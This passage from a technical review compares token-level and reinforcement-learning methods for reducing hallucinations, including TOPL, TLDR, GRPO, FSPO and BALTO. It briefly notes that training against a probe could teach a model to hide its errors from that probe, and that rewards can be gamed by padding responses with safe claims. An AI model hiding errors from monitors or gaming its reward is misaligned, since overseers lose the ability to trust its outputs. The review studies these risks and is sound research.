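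$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[z_k \log p_k + (1-z_k)\log(1-p_k)\right].$$

Training changes only the head and rank-4 LoRA matrices. The matrices are in the first 30 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, the first 28 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32, and the first 28 of Gemma-3-4B's 34. After training, the researchers discard the head, add the LoRA matrices to the original weights, and reconnect the upper layers. The model then generates text in the usual way.

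The planted-error summaries are off-policy because another model wrote them. SFT on them pushes a model to copy the other model's wording at every token. TOPL labels the words "Marie Curie shared the" as 1, but its loss does not push the model to write them, and an equally accurate paraphrase would get the same label. Huang and colleagues consider this a main advantage of the method.

However, training with this loss does not guarantee better writing. The head judges each token after the model has read it, but when writing, the model must choose the token first. At the word "the", just before the year, the loss measures only whether the model judges "the" correctly. To improve writing, what the model learns from rejecting "1905" must carry over to that earlier position, where the model chooses the year. This could plausibly happen because the model must look up the year in the document to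 judge "1905", and the changed layers may then carry more of the document's content forward at every position, but this is untested.

### TLDR and the problem of strength

The closest forerunner is *TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which built a token-level reward model for images and text to detect hallucinations. Two of the researchers also worked on TOPL. A language model made small false edits to image captions and answers about images, and a vision-language model learned to label each token as good or bad. The head was on the last layer, and the LoRA matrices had rank 512.

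As a detector, the version based on PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model, labelled 98.6% of tokens correctly. More than 95% of the tokens were good, so labelling every token good would have scored above 95%. The detector's average precision on the bad tokens was 41.3%.

Fu and colleagues then removed the head, put back the original output layer, and found that the model had become better at answering questions about images. For PaliGemma, this worked only if they scaled the LoRA update down, whereas the Llama model improved on both tasks in the table even at full strength:

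| Strength of the update | PaliGemma: counting | PaliGemma: spatial relations | Llama-3.2-11B: counting | Llama-3.2-11B: spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 69.2 | 78.3 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| 0.25 | 71.7 | 80.4 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| 0.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 61.7 | 65.7 |

At full strength, PaliGemma's scores are so low that it had probably stopped giving usable answers. This may be because the head reads the last hidden state, which the output layer also uses to choose words. The output layer computes the logit of each word $w$ as the inner product of a fixed vector $u_w$ with that hidden state. If training moves the hidden state by an amount $s$ along a direction $v$ that suits the head, the logit of $w$ changes by $s\langle u_w, v\rangle$, regardless of whether $w$ fits the sentence. A small $s$ does little harm, but a large one can outweigh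 the differences between logits that determine the next word.

Hallucination in PaliGemma's captions also fell at a strength of 0.25, from 17.5% of responses to 4.0%. However, these rates were measured with TLDR itself, the same detector the model had been trained to satisfy. The Llama model hallucinated much less to begin with, and its rate fell from 1.88% to 1.72%, but rose to 2.71% at a strength of 0.1.

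The loss acts on the head's score, and the model doesn't use the head when it writes. So it doesn't follow that the loss makes good tokens more likely and bad ones less likely, as Fu and colleagues argue.

### A detector and a push

Huang and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation, based on the form of the LoRA update. A layer with weight matrix $W$ and a LoRA correction turns its input $x$ into

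$$Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,\langle a_i, x\rangle,$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th row of $A$ and $b_i$ the $i$-th column of $B$. The inner product measures how strongly the input matches the direction $a_i$. The layer then adds the vector $b_i$ in proportion to the match. So $A$ can act as a detector and $B$ as a push on the hidden state. With TOPL's settings ($\alpha = 8$, $r = 4$), each adapted matrix has four such pairs and the factor in front is 2. If a supported token gives a match of 0.6, the layer adds $1.2\,b_i$, and if an unsupported one gives −0.4, it adds $-0.8\,b_i$.

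The idea comes from work on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) pairs a behaviour vector with a condition vector. The software checks the condition once, on the first pass, and if it is met, adds the behaviour vector on every later pass. In LoRA, the check happens at every token and the size of the added vector varies. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a LoRA variant in the same terms, but in that variant only the few components with the strongest positive match to an input act on it.

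Any LoRA update, including one from ordinary SFT, can be written as this sum, so the formula alone is not evidence that the matches in $A$ track correctness or that the vectors in $B$ make the text more faithful. Both claims need to be tested.

For the detector, Huang and colleagues projected hidden states through $A$ and measured how well the result separated good tokens from bad ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen good token scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results on Qwen3-8B, with the faithfulness scores from the same analysis, multiplied by 100:

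| Training | AUROC of $A$ | Faithfulness on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.603 ± 0.059 | 84.68 |
| Whole-summary labels (SOPL) | 0.606 ± 0.065 | 84.34 |
| SFT | 0.627 ± 0.067 | 85.30 |
| TOPL | 0.754 ± 0.157 | 87.06 |

TOPL's detector is clearly the best, particularly in the middle and later layers. But TOPL trains the model to tell good tokens from bad ones, so a high AUROC mainly confirms that the training worked. Huang and colleagues also suggest that AUROC indicates how well a method will do on unfamiliar data, though they don't claim that it is the cause. They compare only four methods, and three have nearly the same AUROC, so the evidence for that relationship depends on the fourth.

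For the push, they took the average difference between good and bad tokens, passed it through $B$, and added the resulting vector to the hidden states of the trained model, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\Delta h = \lambda\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\,B.$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages for good and bad tokens. As $\lambda$ increased from negative to positive, faithfulness rose, then fell when the positive push became too large. The SFT model hardly responded. This test is the better of the two because it measures how changing the push affects the text.

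Models trained with DPO or with whole-summary labels also responded clearly, despite their lower scores, so the result isn't unique to TOPL. DPO applied after SFT gave a weaker response. Huang and colleagues conclude that TOPL differs in its detector, which applies the push more selectively. The experiment can't confirm this, because the added vector is the same at every token and bypasses the detector.

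A detector may not be necessary. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option, using LoRA in a single layer. They compared the vectors that LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that nearly all of them lay along the same line. On several tasks, a single trained vector worked as well as LoRA or better. A fixed vector could even teach the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers added this vector whether or not the trigger was present, so it was the rest of the model that made the behavior depend on the trigger.

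A detector may matter more for TOPL than for those tasks, because they involve one general concept, whereas TOPL has to tell neighbouring words apart. One could test this by adding TOPL's average push to the original model at every token, without the detector, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

The account also implies that a model judges best if its layers drive good and bad tokens further apart, which means pushing in the opposite direction after a bad token. When the model writes, this could make a second error more likely after a first. Most tokens are good, so the net effect may still be favourable, but nobody has measured what a TOPL model does after its own mistakes.

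### Scores on 11 summarization datasets

Huang and colleagues trained seven methods on FAVA, all using LoRA at rank 4. SOPL is TOPL with one label for the whole summary, and the TLDR baseline applies the token-level loss with LoRA in every layer. The team tested all seven methods on AggreFact, a collection of 11 summarization datasets, using up to 300 documents from each. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scored every sentence of each summary against its document.

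| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPL | **87.26 ± 0.85** | 86.19 ± 0.09 | **83.98 ± 0.78** |
| TLDR | 85.33 ± 1.32 | 85.10 ± 0.22 | 83.27 ± 0.90 |
| Unlikelihood | 83.70 ± 1.01 | **86.58 ± 0.07** | 83.00 ± 0.07 |
| SFT | 85.11 ± 0.35 | 85.55 ± 0.03 | 82.21 ± 0.43 |
| DPO | 84.73 | 85.63 | 81.23 |
| SOPL | 84.34 | 81.43 | 81.60 |
| Token-level DPO | 80.57 ± 0.03 | 85.42 ± 0.50 | 78.87 ± 0.24 |

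TOPL had the best average over the three models, 85.8, followed by TLDR at 84.6 and unlikelihood at 84.4. It came first on Qwen and Gemma and second on Llama, behind unlikelihood. On Gemma, TOPL's lead over TLDR was 0.71 points, smaller than the variation in either method's score. Unlikelihood's lead on Llama was only 0.39 points, but it is more reliable because both methods' scores varied by less than 0.1.

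The gains are modest. If the scores were percentages of supported sentences, replacing SFT with TOPL would remove about one in seven unsupported sentences on Qwen, one in ten on Gemma and one in 23 on Llama.

The DPO baseline may be weaker than it should be. Its learning rate was 100 to 200 times lower than TOPL's, and with such small LoRA matrices, DPO training may not have changed the models much. The comparison is therefore less informative about DPO than about SFT or unlikelihood.

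TOPL's results were less consistent on held-out examples from FAVA, the dataset it was trained on. It came first on Qwen (86.87) and second to TLDR on Llama (87.10 against 87.61), but fifth of seven on Gemma (81.19), where DPO led (84.78). Huang and colleagues put more weight on the other datasets, which is reasonable for a method meant for unfamiliar text.

Safe filler can raise an average over sentences, as it can raise other precision scores. On Gemma, TOPL's summaries averaged 4.6 sentences, compared with 3.5 for the untrained model and 4.5 for SFT. Huang and colleagues therefore also scored whole summaries for some of the methods, and TOPL came first on all three models. On Qwen and Llama, its summaries tended to be shorter than those from SFT. No consistent difference in length explains the gains, but sentence counts can't show whether a summary has left out something important.

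The method also worked for machine translation, where the supplied text is the sentence to be translated. Qwen3-8B trained on word-level quality labels for four language pairs, such as English to German and Estonian to English. XCOMET, an automatic judge of translations, gave these scores, multiplied by 100:

| Training | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TOPL | 89.47 | 93.00 |
| TLDR | 88.60 | 92.26 |
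| SFT | 88.43 | 91.92 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.06 | 89.72 |

### Which layers and which labels

When Huang and colleagues moved a window of trainable LoRA layers through the model, faithfulness improved most with the window in the middle layers. Adding the early layers improved it further, while adding the final layers helped little or reduced it. They suspect that the final layers are too closely tied to choosing words. This fits PaliGemma's collapse under TLDR. It also fits the main results, where TOPL beat TLDR by 0.7 to 1.9 points, because the two methods differ mainly in whether training reaches the final layers.

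Labels on whole summaries (SOPL) were much less useful than labels on tokens (TOPL). SOPL scored 2.4 to 4.8 points below TOPL. The gap was largest on Llama, where SOPL was the worst of all seven methods. Llama is also the fairest comparison, because it is the only model on which both methods trained the same layers.

Huang and colleagues then varied the share of tokens marked as false in the training data for Qwen3-8B. In the original data, 32.8% of 2.91 million tokens are marked as false, far more than the 5.6% of words in RAGTruth. Training sets of about 1.4 million tokens gave similar results whether 34%, 50% or 67% of the tokens were marked as false.

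This is less surprising than it looks. For a classifier that reads a hidden state $H$, the log-odds that a token is correct are

$$\log\frac{P(H \mid \text{correct})}{P(H \mid \text{false})} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of correct tokens in the training data. The mix affects only the second term, which is the same for every token. Going from 67% false tokens to 34% raises it by about 1.4. A head can absorb this in a single constant, and TOPL throws the head away. A detector such as those Huang and Lane tested keeps its head, which helps explain why it tends to reproduce the error rate of its training data.

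Huang and colleagues found that training on 1.95 million correct tokens alone worked significantly worse than training on a slightly smaller set of 1.82 million, balanced between correct and false tokens. The benefit evidently comes from the contrast between the two kinds. If every label is 1, the head can reduce the loss by always predicting "correct", and the data contain no false tokens from which it could learn the difference.

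### Random labels also improved Qwen

Training on labels chosen by coin toss made Llama and Gemma substantially worse, as expected. The most awkward result was that Qwen3-8B still wrote more faithful summaries than it had before training, even though these labels carried no information about which tokens were false.

Huang and colleagues connect this with *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse with random rewards. The parallel is loose because none of the ten models in the main experiments was Qwen3-8B, and the task was mathematics rather than labelling tokens.

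The explanations for the mathematics result don't easily apply to TOPL either. Shao and colleagues attribute the result to clipping, which limits the size of updates in their algorithm and can amplify what a model already tends to do, but TOPL's loss has no such limit. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to test answers the model had memorized, and reports signs of the same memorization in Qwen3-8B. But MiniCheck compares a summary with its document, so there is no set answer for the model to recall.

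Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that memorization can't fully explain why random rewards improve performance in mathematics, because they also helped some versions of OLMo on newly generated problems. They trained two versions of one model, saved at different stages of its original training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. A model's gain from uninformative training therefore depends partly on its state when that training begins. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and leaves the question open.

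Given this result, TOPL's improvement over the untrained Qwen3-8B is not good evidence that the model learned from the labels. The gap between training on real labels and training on random ones is a better measure. TOPL's lead over other trained methods is somewhat stronger evidence, since those methods may also improve regardless of whether the labels are real, though not necessarily by the same amount.

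This matters because so much of the evidence comes from Qwen3-8B. The AUROC comparison, the experiments on the mix of labels and the translation test all used it, and TOPL also has its largest lead on it. Random labels damaged Llama and Gemma, which is better evidence that the labels matter. But on those two models, TOPL either came second or led by a margin that could be due to chance.

### No test of answers from memory

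Huang and colleagues always gave the model a source text, so their results don't show whether TOPL would make it more accurate about the world. The model can learn to judge "1905" by comparing it with the source text, and that skill works for any text. Without a source text, it can recognize the error only if it already knows when Curie won the prize.

If the model already knows a fact, learning to judge statements about it might help the model use that knowledge more reliably when it writes. If it doesn't, it can only memorize the verdict, which resembles the training on unknown facts that damaged other knowledge in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. FAVA's data could be used to test this directly because its errors are also false in the real world. A researcher could remove the documents, train on the same labels, and measure accuracy on questions such as those in PopQA, separately for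 facts the model knew before training and facts it did not.

Other gaps are easier to fill. The summarization training used only planted errors, no model had more than 8 billion parameters, and there were no tests of mathematics, programming or instruction following after the merge. Those tests matter because a model can get better at judging words while losing the ability to answer simple questions, as PaliGemma's collapse shows.

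## Assigning credit to single words in reinforcement learning

TOPL and most of the earlier methods train on a fixed set of texts. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it has just written, so the errors in that text are ones the current model makes.

Sampling from the model also makes penalties safer, because gradient ascent pushes hardest on improbable words and the model rarely produces them. If the model gives a false token a probability of $p$, the push on its logit is $1-p$ when the token appears, but the token appears only a share $p$ of the time. The average push is therefore $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001 for a token with a probability of 0.001. If a fixed training text contained the same token, the push would be 0.999 every time.

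### One score for every token

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, often eight, and a checker gives each one a reward $r_i$. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

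Every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage. Training multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by this advantage, so the token becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping stops this update for a token once its probability has moved by more than about 20% since the model wrote the response.

Suppose the model answers a question about Marie Curie eight times, and two answers have no errors. If those two get a reward of 1 and the others 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token in the two error-free answers then gets an advantage of +1.73, while each token in the other six gets −0.58, including the 39 correct tokens around "1905". If all eight answers contain an error, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

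An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in a response. GRPO avoids training a second model by using the group's average reward instead. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an idealized algorithm that uses the current model's true performance. The average is therefore a good standard for comparing whole responses, but it can't identify which words led to the reward.

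### Rewarding false statements in correct answers

A single score can also reward false words. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before the final answer, and the reward often depends only on that answer. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models with GRPO on questions about stories or general knowledge. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement.

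The researchers took false statements from responses with correct final answers and turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one option. After training on the response, the models chose that option 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements about questions left out of training, the rise was 0.17 points. The models had also practised the questions in the first group, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward. False statements from responses with wrong final answers to the same questions would be a better control.

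Models memorized false statements that they had retracted in the next sentence almost as strongly as those they had not retracted. They also memorized false statements more strongly on hard questions, and GRPO's formula may explain why. If only one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets +0.38. A false statement in the only correct answer is therefore reinforced seven times as strongly as one in a correct answer to the easier question.

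Many versions of GRPO add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but the penalty reduced the memorization score on the story questions by only 0.52 points, from 5.66. In *DeepSeekMath*'s gradient, the penalty adds $\beta(p_{\text{ref}}/p - 1)$ to a token's advantage. With $\beta = 0.001$, as in this experiment, a token whose probability has doubled gets a correction of −0.0005, which is tiny compared with typical advantages.

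Atmakuru and Goyal suggest supervising the reasoning more directly, but they note that a model that proposes a false statement and then rejects it has reasoned correctly overall. Penalizing the statement might discourage the model from exploring alternatives, and this exploration helps it solve mathematical problems.

### Rewards for statements and sentences

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLFH, which rewards individual statements. The model being trained splits its own response into statements, compares each with passages from Wikipedia, and gives it one of five verdicts from "correct" to "wrong". It also rates how informative each statement is. A second reward, for informative sentences, discourages the model from saying too little, but grows only slowly as a sentence becomes more informative.

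RLFH places the reward for a statement on its last token. If the false Curie sentence counts as one statement, the penalty falls on "Physics", and RLFH relies on PPO to pass it back to earlier words. If the reward predicted by PPO's second model drops as soon as "1905" appears, that token gets most of the penalty.

The researchers also tried adding up the same feedback over each sentence or the whole response. They trained on questions from HotpotQA and measured factuality with FActScore on three sets of prompts, two of them unlike the training data:

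| Model and level of reward | Average FActScore | Biography prompts answered | Correct / false facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 63.8 | 73% | 20.9 / 23.1 |
| Whole response | 65.1 | 65% | 20.2 / 20.0 |
| Sentence | 65.5 | 64% | 19.7 / 18.4 |
| Statement | 66.8 | 59% | 17.5 / 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 63.9 | 84% | 17.7 / 12.5 |
| Whole response | 64.7 | 88% | 15.9 / 9.3 |
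| Sentence | 66.9 | 92% | 17.1 / 10.8 |
| Statement | 68.6 | 79% | 17.3 / 11.0 |

Statement-level rewards gave the best average score for both models. With Llama, they also kept more correct facts than a single reward did. As rewards became finer, Qwen gave fewer correct facts and answered fewer prompts, so part of its gain came from giving less information.

FSPO, which Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, introduced, keeps GRPO but can reverse the advantage for individual sentences of the reasoning. A checker compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages and labels it supported, neutral or contradicted. The reward for the whole response is 1 for a correct final answer, or 0 for a wrong one, plus the average of the sentence verdicts, which count as 1, 0 and −1. FSPO then adjusts the resulting advantage, as this table shows for the two values from the Curie example:

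| Advantage of the response | Supported sentence | Neutral sentence | Contradicted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| −0.58 | +0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A sentence that the passages contradict thus becomes less likely even if the final answer is right. But a false statement that the passages don't mention counts as neutral, and is still rewarded when the final answer is right. The size of the change also depends on the total reward for the response, so the likelihood of a false sentence hardly changes if that reward is average. By Li and Ng's own formula, the learning signal disappears when all responses in the group have the same total reward, although they argue that a verdict on one sentence guarantees a signal.

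The training data consisted of 2,000 questions with evidence and 8,000 math problems. TruthfulQA and HalluQA measure how often the model's answers are true, and HaluEval-QA measures how often it picks the correct answer from two. All figures are percentages.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | HaluEval-QA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, untrained | 38.2 | 39.5 | 48.0 | 35.7 |
| With FSPO | 58.4 | 52.0 | 83.0 | 75.5 |
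| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 26.4 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 33.1 |
| With FSPO | 41.1 | 42.0 | 67.1 | 68.3 |

The improvement is large, but the table compares FSPO only with models that had no reinforcement learning. In a separate test on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, FSPO did better than plain GRPO, which is the more relevant comparison. Some of the rise on HaluEval-QA may come from better formatting. Guessing should give about 50%, so Llama's 36.7% suggests that it often failed to give a usable verdict.

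A later step-level method from *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also shortened the reasoning. With Qwen3-1.7B, it produced about an eighth as many tokens as plain GRPO and took 29 hours of GPU time to train instead of 36.

### How BALTO divides the credit

BALTO (balanced token-level policy optimization), which Li and colleagues published in June 2026, does not use the advantage of the whole response. A checker, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts the factual claims from a response and compares each with the supplied document. When it rejects a claim, it quotes the smallest piece of text responsible for the error. A program then finds the matching tokens, or marks the whole claim if it can't isolate the error.

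Let $N^-$ be the number of false tokens in the response and $N^+$ the number of tokens in supported claims. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it is false,}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a 40-token response has 2 false tokens and 20 correct factual ones. Each false token gets an advantage of −1 and each correct one gets 2/20, or +0.1, so the advantages add up to zero. The other 18 tokens get 0. These include words such as "the" and the correct words inside a rejected claim. If the false Curie sentence is a single claim, "1905" gets −1 and the words around it get 0.

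Although the advantages balance, the changes to the model don't, because the push on a token's logit is also proportional to one minus the token's probability, as in SFT. If the model gave each false token a probability of 0.5 and each sound one 0.95, the pushes would add up to −1.0 on the false tokens and only +0.1 on the sound ones.

A response without errors gets an advantage of zero on every token, which removes the incentive to pad a correct response with safe claims. Training also reinforces the correct "1903" only when it appears in a response with an error elsewhere, whereas GRPO would reward it directly in an error-free answer. BALTO therefore depends heavily on the document to steer the model to the right replacement.

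Li and colleagues also argue that BALTO trains more steadily than GRPO. Under simplifying assumptions about how the gradients of different tokens are related, they prove that BALTO's updates vary less if the number of false tokens is below half the square root of the response's length. For a 40-token response, that means at most three false tokens. On RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients had an average size of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the two versions of GRPO they tested.

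### Results on three benchmarks

All three benchmarks supply a document, so they measure faithfulness to that document. ConFiQA's documents deliberately contradict real-world facts, so a faithful answer is often false. The faithfulness score is the share of responses in which the checker finds no unsupported claim. Informativeness is the share of responses with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same prompt. The combined score is the product of the two.

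The table gives faithfulness, informativeness and the combined score for Qwen3-8B, in percent. One version of GRPO gives a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole response, and the other uses the share of supported claims as the reward.

| Training | ConFiQA | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 / – / 68.2 | 34.6 / – / 34.6 | 40.4 / – / 40.4 |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 |
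| GRPO, share of claims | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 |
| FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 |
| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 |

BALTO has the highest faithfulness and combined score on every benchmark, but most of the gain doesn't require token-level credit. On RAGTruth, GRPO with a single score per response raised faithfulness by 51.6 points, compared with 58.0 for BALTO. On FinLLM-Eval, the percentages are consistent with a test set of 133 questions, so BALTO's lead over the better GRPO version would be one response in faithfulness and nine in informativeness.

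Training on text the model has just written seems to matter more. Li and colleagues also used the checker to correct the model's answers, then trained the model on the corrected answers with SFT or DPO. Faithfulness on RAGTruth reached only 56.2% with SFT and 52.4% with DPO, and informativeness fell to 11.6% after DPO.

With the smaller Qwen3-4B, BALTO again had the highest faithfulness. But the untrained model had a higher combined score on two of the three benchmarks, RAGTruth (62.2 against 53.3) and FinLLM-Eval (57.1 against 37.3), so by this measure the lost information outweighed the gain in faithfulness there.

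The measure probably favours the untrained model, though. That model's informativeness is 100% by definition, because its own responses are the standard. If the software samples answers at random, a second set from the same model would score much lower. For example, if two answers to the same prompt had equal numbers of claims 10% of the time, the second set would score 55%, and the untrained model's combined scores would fall to about 34 and 31. The measure also counts false claims, so a response that drops only one false claim fails just as one that drops every claim does.

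Tests that did not use the training checker also supported BALTO. On MT-RAG, a set of conversations with supplied documents, BALTO raised the overlap with reference answers (token F1) from 36.3 to 40.4, while the better GRPO version reached 38.4. A separate judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, preferred BALTO's responses to those of the other reinforcement learning methods in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was for Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, where the judge preferred the responses from GRPO with the share of claims.

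Li and colleagues suggest that BALTO also protects the model's other abilities, because it changed about 12% of the weights on RAGTruth, compared with 17% for pass-or-fail GRPO. Tests of mathematics or programming would be better evidence, but they did not report any.

### Testing the balance and the labels

Li and colleagues changed one part of BALTO at a time, using Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval:

| Version | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined |
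|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| No positive advantage | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Fixed +0.3 on each sound token | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed +1 on each sound token | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Half the balancing advantage | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Twice the balancing advantage | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| 20% of false tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
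| 20% of sound tokens marked false | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

Using penalties without any positive advantage made the model's responses much less informative. A fixed +1 for each sound token lets the model increase its reward by writing more safe claims without fixing its errors. In the 40-token example, the sound tokens would add 20 points and the false ones would subtract 2. Penalizing the whole claim instead of the smallest span containing the error lowered both faithfulness and informativeness, which is the most direct evidence that precise labels help.

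The exact strength of the balance is less certain. Doubling the positive advantage should have favoured information over faithfulness, but both fell. Faithfulness was also lower with a fixed +0.3 than with either zero or +1. Li and colleagues did not report repeated runs, so chance may account for differences of several points.

In the noise test, marking sound tokens as false did much more damage than missing false ones, partly because there are many more sound tokens. In the 40-token example, missing 20% of the false tokens removes less than half a token from the penalty on average. Marking 20% of the 20 sound tokens as false adds four, so two thirds of the penalized tokens would be sound.

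The checker is better than that, but still makes many mistakes of this kind. People checked its work on 90 samples, 30 from each benchmark:

| Step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 98.4% | 88.8% |
| Judging claims as hallucinated | 81.3% | 92.4% |
| Finding the false tokens in those claims | 94.6% | 89.8% |

Nearly one in five claims that the checker rejected was therefore true. The checker also missed some false claims. If false claims are as easy to extract as true ones, only about 82% of them are both extracted and correctly rejected. The figures for finding tokens cover only correctly rejected claims, so the labels as a whole are less accurate than the last row suggests.

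The same checker supplied the training labels and the faithfulness scores. After training, it flagged no errors in 98.4% of the RAGTruth responses, so its false alarms must have become rare too. The model had probably learned to avoid some sound statements that the checker tends to reject, as well as real errors. Locating the exact words added only about 3% to the checking time. *HARPO* (2026) addresses the checker's errors more directly by training the checker itself with fine-grained rewards, partly on RAGTruth.

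### Using the model's internal signals as a reward

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) notes that methods such as RLFH and FSPO depend largely on external knowledge to detect hallucinations. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, is an alternative that requires less compute.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B to correct its own factual errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked claims with web search, and the researchers trained the probes to reproduce its verdicts. One probe finds factual claims in a response, and another flags those that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores are the main part of the reward. The reward applies to how the model handles a flagged claim, not to the words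 of its original answer.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims by itself. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of the response more cautious, which contributed another 35 points, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. The other 48 points require running probes whenever the model writes. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced even the untrained model's hallucinations by roughly 31%.

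Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per response, compared with 63.6 before training, so its small improvement did not come from saying less. Probe rewards cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

Training a model against a probe could teach it to hide its errors from the probe. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of the work, emphasizes that the probes still work as monitors after training. With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims flagged by the monitoring probes were false, but the probes flagged only 56% of all false claims.

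Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained a small network on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA to estimate the risk of hallucination from the strength of signals in a model's attention layers. They then subtracted the estimated risk from the reward in a system that answers questions from documents. On RAGTruth, the share of answers with unsupported claims was lower than with the strongest comparable system, by 10.7 percentage points with Qwen3-8B and 3.3 points with Llama-2-13B.

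This method still gives one score to the whole answer. It also averages the signals over all tokens, so in a 40-token answer, the signal at a single wrong year makes up only a fortieth of the average. Scoring each token separately would avoid that, but *PAIR* (2026) reports that simple probes fail when the earlier text already contains errors, which is common because errors tend to cluster.

### What developers have published

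OpenAI has published results on factuality but has publicly described its methods only in general terms. OpenAI reported "significant advances in reducing hallucinations" in the GPT-5 system card (August 2025). Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in the company's internal tests on prompts about medicine, law and finance.

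The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* lists OpenAI's methods as reinforcement learning from human feedback, external tools, document retrieval and fact-checking systems. In the preview system card for GPT-5.6 (June 2026), OpenAI describes where its training data comes from and how it filters the data. Neither description is specific enough to tell whether OpenAI rewards whole answers, claims or single tokens.

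Reports on open models are more specific about rewards. Atmakuru and Goyal cite the DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron 3 Nano and Olmo 3 reports as examples of reinforcement learning on knowledge questions with outcome-based rewards.

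## Effects on refusals and other safety behaviour

Tests of token-level and contrastive training mostly count false statements, but a model that makes fewer of them isn't necessarily safer. Its remaining errors may include the harmful ones. The training may also make the model more willing to help with dangerous requests, or make its errors harder to spot. Most of the evidence on these risks comes from other kinds of training.

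### Fewer errors and less harm

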